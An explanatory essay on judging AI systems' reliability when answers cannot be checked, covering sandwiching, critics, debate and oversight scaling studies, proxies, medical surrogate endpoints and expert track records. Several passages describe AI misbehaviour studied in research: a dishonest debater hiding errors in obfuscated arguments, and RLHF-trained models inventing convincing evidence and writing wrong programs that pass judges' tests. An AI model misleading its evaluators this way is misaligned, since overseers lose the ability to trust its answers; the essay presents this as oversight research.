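Researchers also use such answers to test evaluation methods. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an arrangement she called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a model that is better at some task than one group of people but worse than another, such as a model that knows more medicine than most laypeople but less than doctors. The less knowledgeable group tries to get good answers out of the model without the experts' help. Afterwards, the experimenter uses the experts' answers to judge how well the method worked.

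Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could check a more capable model's answers in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and on long texts that they did not have time to read properly. They could chat with a model that was often wrong. They did better than either the model alone or unaided people, but worse than experts. Participants were evidently able to reject some of the model's mistakes without an answer key.

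Suppose that in such an experiment, laypeople using some method judge a model's medical answers correctly 85% of the time, as marked by doctors. The 85% is the accuracy of the laypeople and their method together, not the reliability of the model, which the doctors could have measured directly by marking its answers. The experiment is useful because people may later want to apply the method to a model that knows more than any doctor. No one could then mark the laypeople's judgments, so people would have to hope that the 85% still applied.

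If it does, they know the evaluator's accuracy, which they need to correct for her errors. But there are reasons to expect her accuracy to be lower. The new questions will probably be harder, and a more capable model may make mistakes that are more difficult to notice. If she takes advice from the model she is grading, her errors are also unlikely to be independent of the model's. In the extreme case, she believes everything it tells her, agrees with it on every question and learns nothing about its reliability.

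### Critics and debaters

An evaluator can instead use a critic, a model that looks for mistakes in the answer. A long program may contain a mistake that she would never find by herself, but if the critic flags line 412 and explains the error, she may be able to confirm it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

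When a critic finds no problems in the code, the result is harder to interpret. The code may be sound, or the critic may not be good enough to find its flaws.

In a debate, each side criticizes the other's claims. Goldman discusses a novice who listens to two experts argue and cannot tell whether what they say is true. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman thinks this is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first expert knows more. He has less confidence in how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, because a well-coached witness can reply that way without knowing much.

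In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested a stronger version for AI models, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge, who may know far less than either of them, picks the winner. They hoped that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. For example, suppose one debater gives a false total for a list of 1,024 numbers. The second debater asks for the totals of the first and second halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be wrong, so the second debater picks a wrong half and asks for it to be split again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has then done ten additions and looked up one number, instead of the 1,023 additions needed to add up the whole list.

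Each time, the judge relies on the opponent to pick the half that contains the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a case where the opponent can't do this, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows there must be a mistake somewhere but cannot find it. Since nobody has pointed out an error, the judge cannot distinguish the argument from a sound one.

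Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people who knew a long text wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer. People who had not read the whole text did no better when they saw the arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported a much better result. Two AI models with access to a story argued over several rounds for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by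 having each one draft several arguments and use the one rated most convincing. This is encouraging because more persuasive debaters might have misled the judges instead.

However, the judges in this experiment could have understood the story if they had seen it, and a genuine quotation can settle a question about a story. It is less clear that debate helps a judge who has all the information but cannot follow the subject. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the judge could not see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in the mathematics and logic questions.

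In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied how much stronger than its overseer a system can be before oversight fails. They had models of different strengths play four games against each other and measured the gaps in Elo points, the chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. From the results they calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap with a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. The rate was about 52% for debate, 10% for a game in which one model hides a flaw in a program and the other has to spot it, and 9% and 14% for the remaining two games. The rates were lower still for larger gaps. The percentages are rough because they come from curves fitted to simple games, but they give little support to the idea that a weak overseer can keep up with a much stronger system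 just by having help from intermediate models.

### Questions with no check at all

No calculation or future event can show whether the First World War would have broken out in 1914 if Franz Ferdinand's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo, and nobody already knows the answer. Other answers are only temporarily out of reach, as with the Santa Fe eclipse and, while OpenAI withheld it, the Yang–Mills proof. But an evaluator who has to decide today can't check those either.

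Huyen compares developers who build only what they can measure to someone who looks for a lost key under a lamppost because the light is there. Evaluators can make the same mistake if they ask a system only for answers they can check, such as a number's factors, a program or a forecast of next month's events, when they want its advice on something else.

Two models could still debate the question about the driver, and a judge could pick a winner, but nobody could measure how often judges are right on questions like that one. Khan and colleagues could report that their judges were right 88% of the time only because the researchers already had the correct answers to the questions about the stories. A historian who relied on the judge's verdict would have to assume, without being able to check, that debate works about as well for questions like the one about the driver as it does for reading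 comprehension.

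## When a proxy tells you something about reliability

When nobody can check the answer, the verdict in a debate is only a proxy for the truth, like a witness's confidence or a doctor's diploma. A proxy helps an evaluator if she can observe it without knowing the right answers and it is more common among reliable systems than unreliable ones. That difference must also hold for the system she is judging, not only for systems studied earlier.

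Fred's perch in Craig's village meets all of these conditions, as long as Fred climbed the tree to look out for tigers. If he has fallen asleep there, he looks much the same from below. Being in a treetop is still a good sign of reliability in general, but not in Fred's case.

### What one feature is worth

Suppose an evaluator has 100 systems to choose from, and 50 are reliable, meaning that at least 90% of their answers are true. If 80% of the reliable systems and 30% of the unreliable ones share some feature, then 40 reliable and 15 unreliable systems have it. A system picked at random from those 55 has a 40/55 chance of being reliable, or about 73%, up from 50% for all 100 systems. For one picked from the 45 without the feature, the chance is 10/45, or about 22%.

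This is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds that the system is reliable start at 1 to 1, and seeing the feature multiplies them by 80/30, which gives 8 to 3. The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only 10 systems in 100 were reliable, 8 of those and 27 of the other 90 would have the feature, so a system with the feature would have only a 23% chance of being reliable.

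The 80% figure is useful only alongside the 30% figure. If 80% of the unreliable systems also acquire the feature, she is choosing among 40 reliable and 40 unreliable systems, and her chance of picking a reliable one is back to 50%. If 90% of them acquire it, the feature counts slightly against a system.

The 73% is the chance that a system belongs to the reliable group, not the share of its answers that are true. If reliable systems get 95% of their answers right on average and unreliable ones 60%, the feature raises the share of true answers she should expect from 77.5% to about 85%.

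A second feature of the same strength would raise the 73% to 88%, but only if the two features occur independently within each group. For example, if everyone who finishes a course receives both a diploma and a white coat, and nobody else has either, an evaluator who has seen the diploma learns nothing more from the coat.

### Where the link comes from

The calculation took the 80% and the 30% as given. Finding them requires sorting systems into reliable and unreliable ones and counting how many in each group have the feature. But to sort them, someone has to measure their reliability directly, which the evaluator was using the proxy to avoid. The central difficulty with proxies is that people cannot learn how a proxy relates to the truth from the proxy itself.

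One way to learn whether a proxy tracks reliability is to test it on questions the evaluator can check, then apply the result to those she can't. For example, she might mark 1,000 factual answers, find that a system is right more often when it claims to be sure, and then trust its confident answers to counterfactual questions about 1914. This assumes that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way for both kinds of question.

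She can also derive the link from how the system works. The philosopher Juan Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of a microscope. People can trust it without already knowing what is on the slide, partly because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it. This only moves the problem, though, because somebody had to establish those laws, largely with things that people could check in other ways.

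Finally, the evaluator can assume something about the statistics of errors. If three sources make conditionally independent errors and each does better than chance, she can calculate how often each is right from their agreement rates on yes/no questions, without marking any answers. If the errors are not independent, the calculation will give a wrong figure, which may still look plausible.

Durán calls facts such as the microscope's design and calibration "reliability indicators", and wants people to judge algorithms by them as well. He sets aside how an indicator comes to confer reliability, which is what an outside evaluator most needs to know. But one of his examples shows why merely observing a link may not be enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It ranked a random criminal's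 photograph above a random non-criminal's with a probability of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the program, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original program had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán replies that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of his face, however well the program sorts these photographs. He also doubts that the program would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out differences in lighting, angle and clothing, but they had no explanation of why a face would reveal whether someone is a criminal. Without one, there is little reason to expect the pattern to hold for people who aren't in the photographs.

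### Two good links can make a useless chain

An evaluator who has no direct evidence that a proxy goes with the truth may try to infer this from two other correlations. Suppose that models with higher scores on some benchmark get better ratings from experts, and that models with better ratings give more true answers, with a correlation of 0.7 in both cases (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). The correlation between benchmark scores and true answers could still be about −0.02, so the two correlations don't show that a high score is a sign of true answers.

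A correlation behaves like the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of just under 46 degrees. If the arrow for ratings lies between the other two, the arrows for the benchmark and for truth are about 91 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is −0.02. If the other two lie on the same side of it, they may coincide, which gives a correlation of 1. In general, when the two links have correlations r₁ and r₂, the lowest possible correlation from end to end is

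r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With both at 0.7, this is 0.49 − 0.51.

Good Morning America reports a real example from baseball that three statisticians published in 2001. Among New York Yankees who batted regularly, players with more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs. But players with more triples did not tend to have more home runs, probably because triples take speed and home runs take strength.

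Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out how strongly A must correlate with B, and B with C, to guarantee a given correlation between A and C. This matters when the two correlations come from different studies. If they are equal, each must be above about 0.71 to guarantee even a slightly positive correlation between A and C. The online essay *When is correlation transitive?* calls this condition strict, but adds that two positive correlations do tend to produce a positive third one on average. If a benchmark correlates with ratings, and ratings correlate with truth, that is therefore some evidence that the benchmark correlates with truth, but an evaluator who relies on it should look for a case where somebody measured both the benchmark and the truth.

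### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because the outcomes that matter most to patients are often slow to appear. A trial that counts deaths may take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and treat an improvement in it as a sign that patients will live longer.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set it out, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Prentice turned this into criteria that researchers could apply to data. The surrogate has to predict the true endpoint, and a treatment that changes the surrogate has to change patients' average risk. The most demanding criterion is that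 the surrogate must capture the treatment's entire effect. If λ is a patient's risk of dying at a given time, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, then

λ(S, Z) = λ(S)

In other words, once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure, she learns nothing more about his risk by asking which drug he took.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Most drugs do more than one thing to the body. Checking the criterion also requires a trial that records deaths as well as blood pressure, the kind of trial the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

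The standard example of a failed surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors often have extra, early heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors also had a plausible explanation, since extra beats can turn into a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. It seemed reasonable to expect that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives.

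The researchers first gave patients one of three drugs to see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), it did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%. Only these patients went on to the main part of the trial, in which the researchers randomly assigned them to continue with the drug or take a placebo.

The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, when they saw the death rates. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The trial's final report, *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), attributed 43 deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group to disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were meant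 to prevent. It described the mechanism behind the extra deaths as unknown.

Philosophers disagree about what this case shows. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, Jeremy Howick uses it to argue that doctors should prefer statistical evidence to reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that the drug companies' money distorted the evidence too badly for the case to support this conclusion. Howick's reading also leaves out that the statistics available before the trial were misleading too. Patients with more extra beats did die more often, but this comparison between patients did not show what would happen if a drug removed the beats.

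Statisticians now measure the two things separately. Weir and Taylor describe one measure of how well the surrogate predicts the outcome for individual patients, and another of how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across many trials. An evaluator of AI models needs to make the same distinction. Models that explain their answers at length may be more reliable than those that don't, yet training a model to write longer explanations might not make it more reliable.

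A treatment can do harm even when the surrogate protects patients and the treatment works only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example that shows how. Of 1,000 patients, 300 have fragile hearts and 700 have sturdy ones. Among the fragile patients, 98% survive if their extra heartbeats are suppressed, and none survive otherwise. Among the sturdy patients, 98% or 99% survive either way.

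| | Extra beats suppressed, no drug | Extra beats suppressed, drug | Survivors, no drug | Survivors, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 fragile patients | 98% | 79% | 288 | 232 |
| 700 sturdy patients | 2% | 99% | 686 | 693 |
| All 1,000 | 31% | 93% | 974 | 925 |

The drug suppresses extra beats in three times as many patients, but nearly all the gain is among people who would have lived anyway. It does worse than no drug among the people whose lives depend on it. Someone who looked only at the bottom row of heartbeats would think the drug was a great success.

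*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude this result. Patients with better surrogate values must not do worse, the treatment must not shift the surrogate values downwards, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The drug in the example violates the last condition. Of the patients whose extra beats continue, about 10% survive with the drug and 97% without it. Discovering this violation requires counting the survivors.

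A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* therefore says that researchers must specify the outcome, class of treatment and population the surrogate is meant for. An evaluator should be equally specific about a proxy for reliability, because a proxy that tracked reliability in last year's models may not track it in this year's, which were trained differently.

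### Detectors for waves that nobody had seen

In medicine, researchers can eventually count deaths, but the sociologist Harry Collins studied a case with no such check. In the late 1960s, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars that were supposed to vibrate very slightly when a wave passed. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing.

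Either Weber's detectors were better than the others or they were recording noise. To find out which detector was good, physicists needed to know whether waves were reaching the Earth and how strong they were, but they needed a good detector to learn that. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He thought no test could break it, and that physicists settled the matter by negotiation. Weber had a technical answer to every objection but could not persuade his colleagues.

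Some of the physicists tried calibrating a bar by giving it a small electrical pulse of known strength and checking whether the program that analysed its vibrations registered the pulse. The critics' program detected these pulses better than Weber's. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape, and that his program might detect those better. Collins agreed that the test depended on whether the pulses resembled real waves. A surrogate signal shows how well a detector picks up the real one only if the detector responds to both in the same way, and physicists could not check this before anyone had detected a real wave.

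Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of physics, answered Collins in 1994. He argued that calibration is usually sound. For example, physicists can test a spectrometer on the well-known lines of hydrogen before measuring an unknown substance. He conceded that calibration alone could not settle the dispute over gravitational waves, but he thought the critics had other good reasons to reject Weber's claim. They had also analysed their data by Weber's method and still found nothing. And Weber had reported simultaneous pulses in one of his detectors and another group's, but he had confused two time zones, and the recordings were about four hours apart.

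Franklin's last point is the strongest, because the physicists could see that mistake without knowing whether gravitational waves had reached the Earth. A method that finds simultaneous pulses in recordings made four hours apart will find them whether or not waves are present. In the terms of the Bayesian example, the feature is as common when the claim is false as when it is true. Franklin's reply does not show that the artificial pulses resembled real waves, so Collins was right that this remained an assumption. But physicists could have reasons to make that assumption, since Einstein's theory predicts what different sources of waves should produce.

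Physicists later used that theory to test themselves as well as their instruments. In 2010 a small team secretly added an artificial signal to the data from LIGO, a much more sensitive detector. Their colleagues found the signal and wrote a paper about it before learning it was fake. LIGO detected its first real wave in 2015, which was far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered.

### When people select on the proxy

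A witness, a company or an AI developer often has a reason to make a proxy look good, unlike the heart or a gravitational wave. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and apply it to anything from exam results to hospital waiting times. For example, if employers hire only people with a diploma, everybody has a reason to get one, including people who learn nothing from their studies.

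This can happen without anyone cheating. Take the feature that 80% of reliable systems and 30% of unreliable ones have. Suppose developers retrain any system that lacks it until it appears, up to five attempts in all, and that each attempt is independent and leaves the system's reliability unchanged. Nearly every reliable system then ends up with the feature, but so do 83% of the unreliable ones. The chance that a finished system with the feature is reliable is therefore 55%, not 73%. With up to ten attempts, it is 51%.

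Human approval is a proxy of this kind. Developers of AI models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to rate a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict the ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers because they sound good, a model can score higher by sounding better, even if its answers are no more accurate.

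Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained two models, both small even at the time, one to answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it twice, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and once with a general reward model based on the public's preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the second model when its program passed the two easiest available tests, a simple substitute for a human judge.

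Wen and colleagues then asked 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had the passage but only three minutes to decide. The students had ten minutes and could run the program. For each task, Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions at random and compared the judgments with an answer key. Correctness barely changed with training, but approval rose in all three cases, and the judges made more mistakes.

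| | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the task-specific case, the readers did worse than chance. After training, the model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students thought of. One program passed all of a student's tests but only 27% of the full set. Before training, the model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the full set but usually failed the student's first test.

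The programming reward also illustrates the problem with chaining correlations. Wen and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.59 between the reward and their human judges' verdicts. Human judgments correlated with correctness at 0.49. On those two figures alone, the correlation between the reward and correctness could be anywhere from −0.41 to 0.99. The way the reward works rules out a negative correlation, because a program that passes all the tests must pass the two easiest.

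*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published on ICLR Blogposts, casts doubt on the experiment with passages. The training code cut off the passages so early that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The critics gave both the model and the general reward model the full passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%.

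The critics reran only that one case and did not repeat the study with human judges. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy was barely above chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so part of the original result may have depended on the older model. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. But in the version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. Wen's team replied there that such cuts are common in practice, and that it had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

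The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, though the critics still consider this a plausible risk. But the human judges, who had the passages, still approved of more wrong answers after the model had trained on a reward that could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the critics' corrected version, the reward model could compare an argument with the passage, and finding the right answer became a good way to earn a high score. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model similarly gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. Selecting on a proxy is therefore most dangerous when being right is not the easiest way for a system to improve its score.

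## Using answers that can be checked to judge those that cannot

An evaluator who can check only some of a system's answers can use its accuracy on those to estimate its reliability on the rest. Patients do this when they trust a doctor who was right about their past complaints, as do investors who follow an analyst whose earlier forecasts came true.

The system in the earlier example got 34 of 40 checkable questions right, and its answers to another 60 were unmarked. If the evaluator assumes that it does equally well on those 60, she can expect another 51 right answers, for a total of 85. This single figure depends on the assumption, because from marking alone she knows only that the total is between 34 and 94.

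### What a clean record shows

A system that answers 100 checkable questions without a mistake may still have an error rate above zero. If its error rate were 3%, it would answer all 100 correctly with a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make this even less likely. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of questions, so 300 answers without a mistake would lower it to 1%.

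This calculation assumes that she drew the 100 questions at random from the pool she cares about. Checkable questions rarely meet that condition. Many become checkable only when somebody finds the answer, so questions that nobody has been able to answer are left out. To apply the 3% to unchecked questions, she has to assume that they resemble the checked ones in whatever makes a question hard for this system. Sharing a subject is not enough. A tax adviser may have filled in 100 ordinary returns correctly, but her clients can't tell from this whether she is right about a new kind of trust that no court has considered.

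A track record also has to include failures. The OpenAI results with Lean proofs include none, because Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false result. They therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate of the results without Lean proofs. To estimate that rate, somebody would have to pick results at random and determine whether each one is true or false.

### Seed questions

Engineers and scientists often need estimates of quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. In the 1980s Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the classical model, which uses experts' track records to make such estimates. Advisers used it throughout the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and the World Health Organization used it to study food-borne disease.

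Colson and Cooke (2017) explain the procedure in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Besides the questions of interest, the analyst asks each expert seed questions, usually about ten. These come from the expert's own field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the expert does not know them. One seed question in a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, while the 48 experts' middle estimates averaged 533.

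Experts usually give three figures for each question: a low one that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The analyst then calculates two scores:

- Statistical accuracy, or calibration, measures how well the true values fit the expert's stated chances. If 7 of 10 true values fall outside her 90% ranges, the analyst asks how often this would happen to someone whose ranges really had a 90% chance of containing the truth. The answer is about once in 110,000 tries, so she gets a very low score.
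- Information measures how narrow her ranges are. An expert who gives huge ranges will seldom miss, but her answers are of little use.

The analyst then averages the panel's answers to the questions of interest, weighting each expert by the product of her two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold get no weight. The scores measure how well an expert knows the limits of her knowledge and how much she knows within them, rather than the share of her answers that are true.

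Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate.

The best test of the weights would use the true values of the quantities of interest, but analysts rarely observe these, so Colson and Cooke held back some of the seed questions. With ten seeds, they set the weights using eight, tested them on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 possible pairs. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about one time in a thousand. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

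Performance weighting's advantage over equal weighting shrinks on hidden questions. When Colson and Cooke scored both methods on the seeds used to set the weights, performance weighting scored about 3.4 times as high on average, but on hidden seeds the ratio was about 1.4. The gain came entirely from narrower ranges, since performance weighting had slightly lower statistical accuracy on hidden seeds across the 49 studies, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, about whether two invasive fish would settle in Lake Erie, also reports a smaller advantage on hidden seeds. In a few other studies the advantage disappeared, and in one from San Diego, performance weighting did worse however Colson and Cooke split the seeds.

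An expert might also do well on ten seed questions by luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and compared the shuffled panels with the real ones. The real experts' performance varied far more than chance could plausibly explain, so a good record on the seeds reflects something lasting about the expert.

Cooke is an author of all these evaluations of his own method. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that an earlier analysis of 40 studies by Lin and Cheng found no significant difference between the two kinds of weights. They reply that its figures do not match those of the standard software, and that its design was unfair to performance weights. Lin and Cheng removed one seed question at a time and predicted its answer with weights based on the rest. Removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, and those raised weights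 are then used to predict its answer.

Even if Colson and Cooke are right about this, their tests show only that a record on some seed questions carries over to others, because the hidden questions were seed questions too. Analysts still have to assume that the record carries over to questions about the melting ice sheet. They try to make that assumption reasonable by taking the seed questions from the same field. The choice of field appears to matter, since in 1988 Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found that experts' results on general-knowledge questions from an almanac did not predict their results on questions in their own field.

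### Following the best record too soon

A track record can mislead even when it consists of exactly the right kind of question. Huang's philosophy paper *Track Records* describes a simulated community of scientists estimating how often a particular coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, and everyone can see how accurate everyone's past predictions have been. The scientists differ in how well they handle evidence, how much weight they give to colleagues' opinions, and how many colleagues they listen to, from the top 5% by track record to the top half. They hear their colleagues' conclusions but don't see their tosses.

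Huang compared this community with one whose members ranked each other in the same way but relied only on their own tosses. Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, listening to the colleagues with the best records made the community less accurate on average. It also greatly weakened the link between how much other scientists relied on someone and how accurate her beliefs were, so an outsider would have had less reason to trust the most respected scientist.

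Early on, luck can give the less accurate scientist the better record. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and one scientist believes this while another believes the figure is 80%. If the first three tosses they predict are all heads, which happens about 22% of the time, the second scientist has the better record even though she is wrong. After 50 tosses, the chance that she is ahead is only about 5%. But by then her colleagues may have moved towards her view, and once they all make similar predictions, their records hardly distinguish them.

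When Huang made the scientists wait until the 51st toss before listening to anyone, their accuracy improved considerably. Having half of them choose their informants at random helped less. These results come from a very simple model. Huang notes that a similar model by Bruner and Holman gave much more optimistic results, partly because its scientists learned more slowly whom to consult. An evaluator whose systems do not learn from each other avoids the convergence problem, but she still needs a record long enough to rule out early luck.

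### Accuracy on a new kind of data

Developers of AI models often know how accurate a model was on old data, for which they have an answer key, and want to know how accurate it will be on new data, for which they have only the inputs and the model's answers. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that developers cannot calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data without further assumptions, even if they know everything about the old data, including the right answers, and everything about the new inputs. Those assumptions must be strong enough to determine how likely each possible answer is to be right for each new input.

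An invented example shows why. A program labels a patient ill whenever his scan shows a shadow. At the first hospital, doctors have established which 100 patients are ill and which 100 are healthy. The scans of 90 ill patients and 40 healthy ones show shadows, so the program is right about 150 of the 200. At the second hospital, the scans of 90 of 200 patients show shadows, and nobody knows who is ill.

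The developer might assume that 90 out of every 130 people with a shadow are ill in both places. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Or she might assume that the disease is rarer in the second place, but that 90% of ill people and 40% of healthy people there still have a shadow. Statisticians call this label shift.

| | First hospital | Second hospital, covariate shift | Second hospital, label shift |
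|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a shadow | 130 | 90 | 90 |
| Patients who are ill | 100 | about 78 | 20 |
| Program's accuracy | 75% | 78% | 63% |

The scans are the same under both assumptions, but the program's accuracy rises under one and falls sharply under the other. The developer could not learn which assumption is correct from more scans without diagnoses. If she makes no assumption, the accuracy in the second hospital could be anything from 0% to 100%.

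Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method that uses the confidence scores a model calculates for its answers. If the model was right on 90% of the old data, the developer finds the confidence level that 90% of its old answers exceeded. She then counts how many of its new answers exceed that level, and if 70% do, she estimates its accuracy at 70%. On a range of image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues point out that their method, like every other, must fail for some kinds of change. It happened to suit the kinds they tried, which they could check because they also had answer keys for the new data.

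### From easy questions to hard ones

In AI research, the gap between checked and unchecked questions is often a gap in difficulty. People can mark a model's answers to school problems but may struggle with research problems. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether a model that learns from easy examples also gets better at hard questions. They gave models such as Llama 2 worked examples or extra training, using questions that ranged from third-grade science to university-level subjects. Their measure was

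(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions, after learning from easy examples, from hard ones or from none. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, so easy examples helped nearly as much as hard ones. It sometimes fell when the difference in difficulty was large.

That is encouraging for someone who wants to train a model, but it is weaker support for using a model's track record on easy questions to judge its answers to hard ones. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard examples and 59% after training on easy ones. The model trained on easy examples scores 90% on Hase and colleagues' measure but still gets 41% of the hard questions wrong. If it also gets 90% of the easy questions right, an evaluator who expected the same accuracy on the hard ones would overestimate it by 31 points.

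*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studied tasks that might be too hard for people to supervise a model on at all. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, summarise its finding that models trained on easy data did not necessarily do well on harder data, but that reward models, which grade answers, could.

Kordi and colleagues' own results are less encouraging than those of Hase and colleagues. They rated the difficulty of questions in six datasets by looking at how thousands of language models had answered them. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

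1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and a model two units short has a 12% chance. Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew, and it sometimes made a model worse. The models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

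They also found that human ideas of difficulty were a poor guide to what was hard for the models. In one set of school maths problems, questions that needed more steps tended to be harder for the models, with a correlation of 0.49. In a set of more advanced problems, the correlation was −0.08. This undermines the most natural way to apply a track record, which is to judge that the unchecked questions are no harder than the checked ones. The evaluator bases that judgement on her own sense of difficulty, which may not match what is hard for the system.

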